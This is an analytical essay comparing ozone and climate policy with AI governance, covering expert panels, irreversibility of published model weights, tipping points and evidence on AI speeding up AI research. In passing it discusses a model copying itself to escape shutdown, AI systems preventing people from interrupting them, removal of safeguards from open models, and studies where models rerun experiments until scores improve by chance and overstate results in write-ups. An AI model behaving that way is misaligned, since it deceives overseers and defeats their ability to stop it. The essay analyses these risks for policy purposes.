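Salvaggio may be right about the copying, since the definitions he lists clearly borrow from one another. But the definition is a small part of the panel's report. He himself quotes a passage in which the panel attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", and the executive summary discusses how few companies control the technology. One reason to drop the phrase "human-defined objectives" is that developers do not fully determine the aims a modern system acquires.

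A better definition could include both facts, for example by saying that people design and train AI systems but cannot fully specify their behaviour. If governments had to approve the definition line by line, the home countries of the largest AI companies would probably resist wording that put more responsibility on those companies, just as rich countries prefer to talk about future emissions.

### The ozone treaty's own panels

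The Montreal Protocol also has expert panels, which people who call for an "IPCC for AI" seldom mention. Ho and colleagues do list the ozone science panel among their precedents, but only in a footnote. The panels now cover science, environmental effects and technology. The protocol's members must convene them at least a year before each review of the controls. Governments do not go through the panels' reports line by line.

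Governments use the panels' advice directly in their decisions. In 1989 the technology panel concluded that eliminating nearly all use of the main CFCs by 2000 was technically feasible. The next year, in London, governments used the treaty's adjustment procedure to require a complete phase-out by that date. The panel has also advised on exemptions, such as one for CFCs in asthma inhalers while manufacturers developed alternatives. Many of its experts came from companies that used CFCs and knew from their own factories which substitutes worked.

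This is a better model for running an AI treaty than the IPCC is. Experts could advise on how far to lower a limit on training computation as methods improve. The question is narrow enough for a small group to answer every few months, as long as companies let it see their methods.

The technology panel's membership would be harder to copy. Engineers at an electronics firm that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs could recommend another solvent without harming the business. But most engineers who understand the most advanced AI work for companies that would lose money if the limits became stricter. An AI panel would have to rely more on academics, government testing institutes and perhaps large customers, who might know less but would have fewer reasons to keep the limits loose.

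The ozone panels also served a treaty, and AI has none. Agrawala argues that the informal assessments that preceded the ozone treaty could not have worked for climate, because cutting carbon dioxide affects whole economies and governments would not accept the conclusions of scientists they had not chosen. One of Tolba's advisers said that ozone became political later, whereas "climate change was born in politics". AI was also political from the start, at least as an international issue, and the stakes for governments are arguably higher than they were for climate in 1988.

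The UN AI Panel has a reputation as an IPCC for AI, but it looks more like the joint ozone assessment of 1986, which also did not need governments to approve its text. That assessment was influential partly because governments had already decided to negotiate on CFCs and needed a common set of facts. The UN AI Panel reports to a dialogue that is not drafting a treaty. Its annual report may persuade some governments to start negotiating, but the IPCC needed the authority it gained from governments' participation to persuade them to negotiate on climate.

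The European Union's AI Act provides for the closest existing counterpart to the ozone panels, a panel of independent scientists who can warn officials that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk. The officials can then impose stricter duties on the model's developer. Because the Act already sets rules for AI, the scientists do not have to persuade anyone that rules are needed.

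## Long-lasting pollution and irreversible steps in AI

Acting late is worse when people can't undo the damage. CFCs that escaped from spray cans in the 1970s are still destroying ozone. Some steps in AI may be even harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it.

### How gases build up and disappear

Ozone loss depends on how much chlorine is in the stratosphere, which reflects decades of emissions. Let S be the amount of a gas in the air, E the amount that people emit each year, and τ its atmospheric lifetime, the average time the gas stays in the air before natural processes remove it. The amount then changes at the rate

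dS/dt = E − S/τ

If emissions (E) stay constant, the stock of a pollutant (S) levels off at E × τ, where τ is the pollutant's average lifetime. At that level, removal matches emissions. Molina and Rowland therefore expected constant production to multiply the amount of CFCs in the air before it levelled off.

The equation also shows why the 50 per cent cut of 1987 was too small. In the late 1980s the air held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, which has a lifetime of 50 years, so natural processes removed about 100,000 tonnes a year. The world was emitting roughly 350,000 tonnes a year, so the amount in the air would have kept rising even if emissions had halved immediately.

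If emissions stop completely, the amount left after t years is

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−t/τ)

where S₀ is the amount at the start. For the two main CFCs this gives:

| Gas | Lifetime | Share left after 50 years | Share left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | About 50 years | 37% | 14% |
| CFC-12 | About 100 years | 61% | 37% |

More than a third of each ozone-depleting gas stays in the atmosphere longer than the gas's average lifetime. The ozone loss it goes on to cause is committed damage, meaning harm that will still occur after the activity causing it has stopped.

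Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. But WMO reports that their level over Antarctica has fallen only about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole. In 2026, thirty years after industrial countries were due to stop making CFCs, the hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. At its peak it covered 27.1 million square kilometres.

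An unusually strong ring of winds around the pole was mainly responsible for the large ozone hole of 2026, and NOAA reported that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. The 2025 hole had been among the smallest in decades, and its peak ozone shortfall was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). Anyone who judged the Montreal Protocol by a single year's hole would have reached opposite conclusions in 2025 and 2026.

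### When the ozone layer will recover

The most widely quoted dates for the ozone layer's recovery come from the 2022 scientific assessment, which a new assessment is replacing. The new executive summary is already out and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The dates in the bottom two rows come from a separate study, *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), which projects when chlorine and bromine will return to their 1980 level.

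| What returns to its 1980 level | Projected year |
|---|---|
| Ozone over most of the world | 2040 |
| Ozone over the Arctic | 2045 |
| Ozone over the Antarctic | 2066 |
| Chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes, if factories leak 0.5% of what they produce | 2066 |
| Chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes, if factories leak as much as they do now | 2073 |

The leaks come from an exemption in the Montreal Protocol, which does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories turn into other chemicals, such as plastics and newer coolants. In the 1990s experts estimated that well-run factories would lose about 0.5 per cent and expected total leaks to decline. But this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and Reimann and colleagues estimated typical losses at 3.6 per cent. At that rate, annual emissions in 2050 would do as much damage as 63,000 tonnes of CFC-11,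 about twice as much as if the original estimate had been right.

The resulting delay is seven years, with a range of 6 to 11. The new date of 2073 is for chlorine and bromine, and ozone can recover before they do, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone there. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) sets 2073 beside the old dates, so a reader could easily but mistakenly think that recovery over most of the world has slipped by 33 years.

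The exemption looked harmless when governments agreed to it. Anyone drafting exemptions for an AI treaty should expect some of them to grow too.

### Why carbon dioxide has no single lifetime

Ultraviolet light breaks up CFC molecules, but almost nothing destroys carbon dioxide in the air. The gas moves into plants, soils and the ocean instead. Surface waters absorb some of it within a few years, but currents take centuries to carry it into the deep ocean, and reactions with rocks and seabed sediments take many thousands of years to remove the rest.

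In 2013 a team led by the Swiss climate scientist Fortunat Joos compared a range of models and fitted a formula to the average share of a release that is still in the air after t years:

f(t) = 0.22 + 0.22e^(−t/394) + 0.28e^(−t/37) + 0.28e^(−t/4.3)

The constant at the start of the formula represents the part that only the slowest reactions remove, so the formula is valid for about a thousand years. The last column below shows the lifetime a gas like CFC-11 would need to leave the same share in the air.

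| Years after release | Share of carbon dioxide left | Matching single lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 26 years |
| 50 | 49% | 70 years |
| 100 | 41% | 110 years |
| 1,000 | 24% | 690 years |

If carbon dioxide had one lifetime, every row would end with the same number.

### Warming after emissions stop

It is mostly wrong, at least for temperature, to conclude from this persistence that much more warming is already locked in, whatever anyone does. This common idea comes from calculations that held the amount of carbon dioxide in the air constant. In 2007, for example, the IPCC estimated that the world would have gone on warming by about 0.1 °C a decade even if greenhouse gases had stayed at their 2000 levels, because the oceans are slow to heat up.

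The amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere can stay constant only if people keep emitting as much as nature removes. Land and ocean currently absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit, so holding the level steady today would mean continuing to emit about half as much as now.

If net emissions fell to zero, land and ocean would keep absorbing carbon dioxide and the amount in the air would start to fall. That would reduce the heating, but the slow response of the oceans would still push temperatures up. These two effects depend on how quickly the deep ocean absorbs carbon and heat respectively, and they roughly cancel. In a 2020 comparison of 18 models by Andrew MacDougall and colleagues, the average temperature change fifty years after carbon dioxide emissions stopped was −0.07 °C, with individual models ranging from −0.36 to +0.29 °C.

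Burning coal and oil also produces sulphate particles that cool the planet and wash out of the air within weeks, so a sudden end to burning would remove that cooling and raise temperatures somewhat. Methane has a lifetime of only about 12 years, so its warming effect would fade after emissions stopped. Self-reinforcing changes, such as thawing permafrost, could add more warming.

If carbon dioxide emissions stopped, temperatures would stay near their peak for centuries and the seas would keep rising. The ozone layer, by contrast, slowly heals once emissions of the chemicals that deplete it stop. How high temperatures peak depends mainly on future emissions, so sea level and the ozone layer give AI risk proponents better examples than global temperature of damage that people lock in before they act.

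### Published models and private ones

The closest AI counterpart to releasing a long-lived gas is publishing a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but it could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

Once a model's weights are published, other people can also remove the developer's restrictions. In February 2025, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, the American company Perplexity released a modified version that answered questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Few people outside China objected, but others could use similar methods to remove a model's safeguards against helping to make weapons.

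A developer can switch off a model when only it has the weights, but it can't switch off copies running on thousands of other people's computers. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

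The pause is good evidence that a developer can stop its own systems, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop for long, since the pause lasted 11 days and OpenAI chose when to end it. A private model also stays reversible only while it stays private. Thieves could steal the weights, or a capable enough model with internet access could copy itself elsewhere, and switching off the original would then achieve little.

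### Knowledge and dependence

Ideas spread even when companies keep them secret. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published a paper describing its training. Other developers could then use the method, and withdrawing the paper would not have stopped them.

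Practical knowledge can fade, though. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on skills that people pass on in person, and that these would disappear if nobody practised them. When the United States began refurbishing some of its warheads in the 2000s, it no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank and took years to relearn the process. It had kept few records, and nearly all the experts had left.

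A long halt to frontier training might have a similar effect, since keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months takes experience that nobody has fully written down. The halt would do little about finished models, because people could still run downloaded copies even if the developers forgot how to make them.

Economic dependence makes stopping more expensive, though not impossible. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics adopted AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent. Because the study compared two periods, other changes could explain part of the drop. But if the doctors had lost some of their skill, switching off the AI would have left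 patients worse off than before the clinics adopted it.

Power stations are the better climate comparison here. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the world's existing fossil-fuel equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if it ran as usual until it wore out. These emissions aren't physically inevitable, because owners could close plants early, but they would lose money and their customers would need electricity from somewhere else. A government that wanted to withdraw an AI system from hospitals and banks would face the same kind of problem, which would be easier to solve if some staff had stayed in practice at working without the system.

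### Copies that last and dangers that may not

The stock equation describes published models badly. Copies do not decay, so their lifetime is effectively infinite, but the danger depends little on how many there are. A million tonnes of CFC-11 destroys about a million times as much ozone as one tonne, whereas the first public copy of a model creates most of the risk because anyone can make more from it. Deleting 90 per cent of the copies would hardly reduce that risk.

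The danger from each copy can also change, unlike that from a CFC molecule. For example, the US National Security Agency developed a secret tool for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft issued a fix for the flaw it exploited in March 2017, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers put the tool online. In May, an attack called WannaCry used it to hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Nobody could take the tool back, but it stopped working on each machine once the owner installed the fix.

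A published model that is good at hacking might become less dangerous in the same way, as defenders use newer models to find and repair flaws. In principle, one could define a lifetime for its danger as the time defences take to reduce the risk to 37 per cent of its original level. Chemistry determines the lifetime of CFC-11, while a model's would depend on how much people spend on defence and what they are defending against. A company can send out a software fix in days, but vaccinating a population against a new virus takes many months.

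A published model can also become more dangerous over time, because users can connect it to new tools or train it further on dangerous material. If a model that looked safe to publish becomes dangerous, the publisher will have no way to correct the mistake.

### The value of being able to choose later

One argument for caution about irreversible steps does not depend on AI resembling a polluting gas or anything else. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper on when to develop a natural area. A government that leaves a valley alone can still dam it later, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. If the government might learn something useful in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value. This holds even for someone who cares only about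 the average result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that going ahead with a new technology brings an immediate gain of 5, then either a further gain of 100 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 500 with probability 0.1.

| Choice | Result if the technology is safe (0.9) | Result if it is dangerous (0.1) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 105 | −495 | 45 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and go ahead only if it is safe | 100 | 0 | 90 |
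| Wait, learn nothing, and go ahead anyway | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Go ahead now, but with the power to stop before any harm | 105 | 5 | 95 |

Waiting gives up the early gain of 5 and may avoid the loss of 500. If q is the chance of learning the truth while waiting, the expected result of waiting is

90q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 50q

This is more than 45 whenever q is above 0.1, so here even an 11 per cent chance of finding out justifies the delay. The bottom row shows that the case for delay depends on irreversibility. If people could always stop in time, going ahead at once would be the best choice, even though the technology would be just as likely to be dangerous.

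Open weights fit this argument well. A developer can offer a model through its own service, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if all goes well. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2, an early language model that it announced in February 2019. It held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month wait had few downsides, but it was less useful than it might have been because two young researchers had already published their own replica in August.

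### What waiting costs

The example puts the loss from waiting at only 5, which may be far too low for a halt to advanced AI as a whole. Some losses from delay are permanent. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 preventable deaths. In the example, if learning the truth were certain, waiting would be justified even with further lasting losses of up to 45. If the chance of learning it were one in two, the limit would be 20.

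The economist Charles Kolstad raised a related objection about climate policy in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases are hard to remove from the air, but the money a company spends on equipment to reduce emissions is also hard to recover. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to delay a precaution as well as to take it. The same reasoning favours a pause with a review date over a permanent ban on AI development, because a pause keeps open the choice to continue.

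Rivals can also remove the option. Suppose there is a probability r that a rival goes ahead while a country waits, and that the country could prevent this by going first. The rival would take all the gains, but the country would share the danger, with an expected loss of 50. Even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth, its expected result would fall to

90(1 − r) − 50r = 90 − 140r

This is less than 45 once r exceeds about 0.32. A country that thinks its rival is more likely than not to go ahead would therefore gain nothing by waiting alone, but it might still gain from an agreement that made both wait.

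The hardest objection is that the knowledge needed may come only from going ahead. A government can study a valley without flooding it, but AI companies often say that they have to build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. If they were entirely right, researchers would learn nothing by waiting, and going ahead would be slightly better, 45 against 40. The companies are probably right in part, since some failures appear only in more capable systems, but researchers can also learn a good deal from existing models.

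Developers could try to learn from real systems while keeping the ability to turn back. They would increase capability a little at a time, keep the weights private, and test each system before building the next. But this works only if no single step is irreversible, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which step would be.

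## Climate tipping points and points of no return in AI

Climate scientists also worry about irreversible changes and have tried to predict what would trigger them. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state. Much of the Greenland ice sheet's surface, for example, is more than two kilometres above sea level, where the air is cold. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Past a certain amount of warming, most of the ice would eventually disappear even if temperatures rose no further.

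Dahlgren compares these thresholds to the moment when AI systems start to improve themselves, and thinks both debates centre on a point of no return. But people who warn about AI mean two different things by this, a loss of human influence and a runaway process in AI research, and neither works quite like the tipping point of an ice sheet.

### A simple model of tipping

A single equation is enough to show how tipping works:

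dx/dt = x − x³ + μ

Here x is the state of the system, such as how much ice has melted, and μ is the external pressure on it, such as warming. The system is at rest wherever the right-hand side is zero. When μ is 0, that happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. A system at −1 or 1 returns there after a small disturbance, but at 0 the slightest push moves it towards one of the other two. In this example, −1 represents an intact ice sheet and 1 represents one that has mostly melted.

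The intact state can exist only if x − x³ cancels μ at some negative x. The lowest value of x − x³ for negative x is −2/(3√3), or about −0.385, at x ≈ −0.58. Once μ passes 0.385, the right-hand side is positive for every negative x, so x rises until it reaches the upper state. The table shows a system that starts intact as μ slowly rises and then falls.

| μ | Where the system settles |
|---|---|
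| 0 | −1.00 (intact) |
| 0.30 | −0.79 (intact) |
| 0.40 | 1.16 (melted) |
| Back to 0.30 | 1.13 (melted) |
| Back to 0 | 1.00 (melted) |
| −0.40 | −1.16 (intact) |

Lowering μ from 0.40 to 0.30 makes an intact state possible again, but the system doesn't return to it because it has settled in another stable state. It returns only when μ falls below −0.385. Similarly, Greenland's bare ground would be lower and warmer than the old ice surface, so regrowing the ice would require a colder climate than the one in which it began to melt.

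Just above the threshold of 0.385, the system moves very slowly at first, so it recovers if μ drops again soon enough. Paul Ritchie and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2021 that, for this reason, slow parts of the climate could briefly overshoot their thresholds without tipping, while fast parts allow much less time.

### Where the climate thresholds may lie

In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence on 16 parts of the climate system and estimated how much warming above pre-industrial levels would tip each one. Their paper, in *Science*, includes these estimates:

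| Part of the climate system | Best estimate | Range | Time the change would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.0 °C | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3.0 °C | About 10,000 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.0 °C | About 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2.0–6.0 °C | About 100 years |
| Atlantic currents that carry heat north | 4.0 °C | 1.4–8.0 °C | About 50 years |

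The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C, which is within or at the edge of every range except the Amazon's. Several of these changes may therefore have begun, or they may still require more than another degree of warming.

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 scientists, lowered the best estimate of the tipping point for coral reefs to 1.2 °C of warming and concluded that reefs were already passing it. In hot water, corals bleach, expelling the algae that feed them, and they die if the heat lasts or returns too soon. Since 2023, more than 80 per cent of the world's reefs have experienced enough heat to cause bleaching. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, did not accept the report's conclusion. He agreed that reefs were declining, but pointed to evidence that corals can adapt and that some reefs might survive 2 °C of warming.

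### The objection to the phrase

In *Nature Climate Change* in 2024, Robert Kopp and colleagues argued that scientists should use the phrase "tipping point" much less because it lumps together very different processes in nature and society. The table above supports them, since a reef can die within ten years while an ice sheet takes thousands to disappear. Someone planning sea walls or fisheries therefore learns little from hearing that both have tipped.

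Kopp and colleagues worry about how talk of tipping points affects policy. People confuse physical thresholds with political targets such as 1.5 °C, although the climate as a whole does not change abruptly at that temperature. Kopp and colleagues consider the physical thresholds too uncertain and abstract to motivate governments or serve as goals.

An experiment published in 2012 by the economist Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg supports this last point. Groups of ten people chose how much money to put into a common pool, and everyone lost heavily if the total fell short of a target. Most groups reached the target when players knew exactly what it was, but nearly all fell short when players knew only a range, because each player was tempted to give a little less and hope the total would still be enough.

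Abrupt changes could still happen, and leaving them out of the discussion would also be misleading. Kopp and colleagues want scientists to name the particular process, and doing so would help in debates about AI too.

### Losing influence before losing control

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, a post from 2020, defined the AI point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. That could be years before any AI system held power. He gave three examples:

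- A company has a superhuman AI system safely contained, but nobody knows how to give such a system the right aims. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to.
- Weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the larger danger seriously.

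Testing the AI system would reveal little about how close the world was to the second or third situation, because the obstacle in both is political. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who drew the parallel with climate change. Ord said that because the effects of emissions are so delayed, people should focus on when they can still act rather than when the disaster happens. Kokotajlo's idea is therefore closer to committed damage than to a tipping point, since it doesn't require feedback.

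The point of no return in AI also lacks a fixed threshold. In the model, the intact state vanishes at 0.385 regardless of the observer, but the date on which people lose influence over AI depends on who they are and what they can do. A researcher whose project needs ten years may run out of time long before a government that can cut the power to a data centre. It can therefore be too late for one plan but not another, and people who believe it is too late for every plan may make that true by giving up.

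Kokotajlo acknowledges that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may already have started. His definition still helps people choose between projects, because it gives them a reason to put less weight on work that will produce results only after the important decisions. It is much less useful as a threshold in a treaty between governments.

### AI that improves AI

The runaway process is easier to express in mathematics. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A simple version of the idea is

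dA/dt = kAᵖ

where A is the capability of AI, k sets the pace, and p measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. The table starts with A = 1 and sets k at 1 per year.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

At p = 1, growth is exponential and A doubles about every eight months. Each doubling takes longer than the last if p is below 1, and less time if p is above 1. At p = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that A would become infinite after two years. In practice, the formula would stop applying before then, once chips, electricity or data ran short, but AI might already have changed a great deal.

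When p is constant, no value of A is a tipping point. If p is 1.5, for example, growth speeds up from the first day. A threshold appears only if p rises as AI takes over more of the research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, analyse how that could happen. In industries from farming to semiconductors, good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which keeps p well below 1. AI research has an additional loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Growth becomes self-sustaining if this loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

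To estimate its strength, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculated a threshold: each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated the actual gain at roughly 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising.

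They also expect that a shortage could weaken the loop again, producing a spurt of growth rather than an explosion. The ice sheet, by contrast, keeps melting after the original warming stops. AI research needs chips and power every day, so a government that could shut down the data centres could stop the loop at any stage. The loop would become a point of no return only if it moved too fast for anyone to interrupt, or if the systems it produced could prevent people from interrupting it.

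### How strong the loop is now

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that the loop is getting stronger. It tested how well AI chooses experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Human experts and AI models decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, and the same AI coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

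The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

To estimate what would happen if the trend continued and also applied to research at the leading companies, Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into a well-known forecasting model, using Kokotajlo's assumptions for the rest. The estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone would produce runaway growth rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe these results as naive extrapolations.

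Other results from the same study are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions, as opposed to the speed of reaching them, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human solutions, so the problems may not have called for invention.

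In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still fell short of its result. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call its progress exceptionally fast.

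The two studies are compatible, because current models can be very good at improving a score and poor at inventing a method. Neither shows how much invention the loop needs. TasteVal is the better guide if most progress comes from tuning and recombining known techniques, while Epoch AI's result is more important if progress depends on occasional new ideas, although one invention is a small sample.

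Evidence from inside a company could help settle this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

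*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, gives the naive extrapolation that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. That is a lot to infer from one speed-up of very uncertain size. A company that adopts a better tool also works faster, but it may then stay at that new pace. For p to exceed 1, the pace would have to keep rising without more people or chips.

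On 2 December 2026 the AI company Scale published another test, which found no sign that the loop could yet run by itself. Yi and Gosai (2026) report in *Introducing RSI Bench* that the best of 13 models closed 29.7 per cent of the gap between a working starting point and a perfect score, averaged over 45 research tasks. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on the tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. These figures make the models seem less capable than they are, because a perfect score can be impossible to reach, such as zero error.

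### How anyone would know

Climate scientists can look for thresholds in the past. About 125,000 years ago, when the world was roughly as warm as it is now or slightly warmer, sea level was at least five metres higher. In 2023 Sally Lau and colleagues found genetic signs that octopuses on opposite sides of West Antarctica had interbred around that time, which was possible only if the ice sheet between them had collapsed and left open water. Scientists can also calculate how ice flows and melts, because the physics stays the same as the world warms.

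A third source of evidence is how a system behaves shortly before it tips. In the model, small disturbances die away at a rate of 3x² − 1, which is 2 when μ is 0 but only 0.19 when μ is 0.38. Recovery therefore takes about ten times as long near the threshold. In 2022, Chris Boulton and colleagues reported signs of this slowing across more than three-quarters of the Amazon rainforest.

Predicting a date from these signals is much harder. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that the Atlantic currents would collapse between 2025 and 2095. The next year Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same kind of method to several sets of data and got dates ranging from 2050 to 8065.

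Forecasters have no past intelligence explosion to study, and no established theory connects the computation that goes into a model to when it could replace its developers. They have to combine capability tests with arguments about what the results imply. The tests also become less informative as models reach the top scores or outgrow the tasks, whereas a thermometer works as well after 2 °C of warming as after 1 °C. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

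### A threshold that nobody notices

According to a research agenda for the red lines campaign, there may be no sudden jump between today's AI and superintelligence, and no big warning shot. People might therefore cross the point of no return without realising it, so useful limits would have to take effect before that point.

Something similar may already have happened with a much milder threshold, Anthropic's early warning for AI's effect on research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version of the report and called a higher figure plausible. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models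 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Crossing it would do no harm in itself. But if a company with all the data can't be certain which side of its own threshold it is on, outsiders have little chance of spotting a vaguer one.

Not knowing where a threshold lies can be a good reason to stop early. If an ice sheet's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3 °C, each tenth of a degree of warming in that range adds five percentage points to the chance of crossing it, so less warming is safer. The same reasoning would apply to AI if there were a well-supported range for its threshold, but nobody has one. Without one, the possibility of an unnoticed threshold could justify stopping at any level of capability, including levels that proved harmless. Even according to the agenda, a ban on models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI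 released in 2020, would probably have been a mistake.

The claim is also hard to test as it stands. If nothing alarming happens, its supporters can say the point has passed unnoticed. Climate scientists sometimes say the same of West Antarctica, but they can also predict which glaciers will keep retreating and roughly how fast, so later measurements could prove them wrong.

People who warn of tipping points or points of no return in AI could make their claim testable by naming the signs in advance. They might predict, for example, that AI will keep speeding up research at a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing, or that by a certain year no government will be able to halt a large training run within a day. Officials could test the second prediction with a drill. Waiting for these signs before setting any limits would raise the UN AI Panel's concern that evidence arrives too late,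 so the tests are better suited to adjusting limits than to deciding whether to have any.

Red lines don't have to coincide with the point of no return. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cooperated when they had a definite target, and governments can create one by agreeing on it, as they did with 1.5 °C. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission could work this way even if nobody knows how dangerous the first such system would be. Kopp and colleagues' warning would apply to this ban too. People who mistake an agreed limit for the danger itself may feel safe just below it and give up once somebody has crossed it.

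## Atmospheric scientists and AI pioneers as public advocates

Nobody can yet measure how close AI is to a dangerous threshold, so governments and voters have to decide which experts to believe. People who warn about AI risk often point out that the scientists who warned about ozone depletion and climate change met with disbelief and turned out to be right. But people with unfounded warnings also meet with disbelief, so the comparison is useful only if today's warnings have the features that made the earlier ones worth trusting.

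### What Rowland and Molina did after 1973

Neither Rowland nor Molina had a background in atmospheric chemistry, so before publishing they asked Harold Johnston at Berkeley to check their calculations. In *Mario J. Molina*, an autobiographical note, Molina recalls Johnston telling them that Ralph Cicerone and Richard Stolarski had independently found the same chlorine reactions months earlier, while studying volcanoes and the planned space shuttle.

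The 1974 paper in *Nature* passed "almost unnoticed" (Rowland, 1987). That September, Rowland and Molina brought five copies of a 150-page technical report to a chemistry conference in Atlantic City. After a press conference there made national news, they had to send out about 250 more. Both men said people should stop releasing CFCs. In *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (Rowland and Molina, 2001), Molina explained that they went to the press to get the government's attention, because nobody else was going to do it.

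Rowland became the main spokesman and spent more than a decade calling for a ban on CFCs. *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 profile in the Los Angeles Times, describes how the industry responded. Company representatives came to his talks to ask hostile questions. In 1977 the president of an aerosol firm suggested that the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. In March 1988, days after the Ozone Trends Panel had confirmed that CFCs were destroying ozone, a television news programme dropped Rowland from a discussion because DuPont's public affairs manager had complained about the choice of guests.

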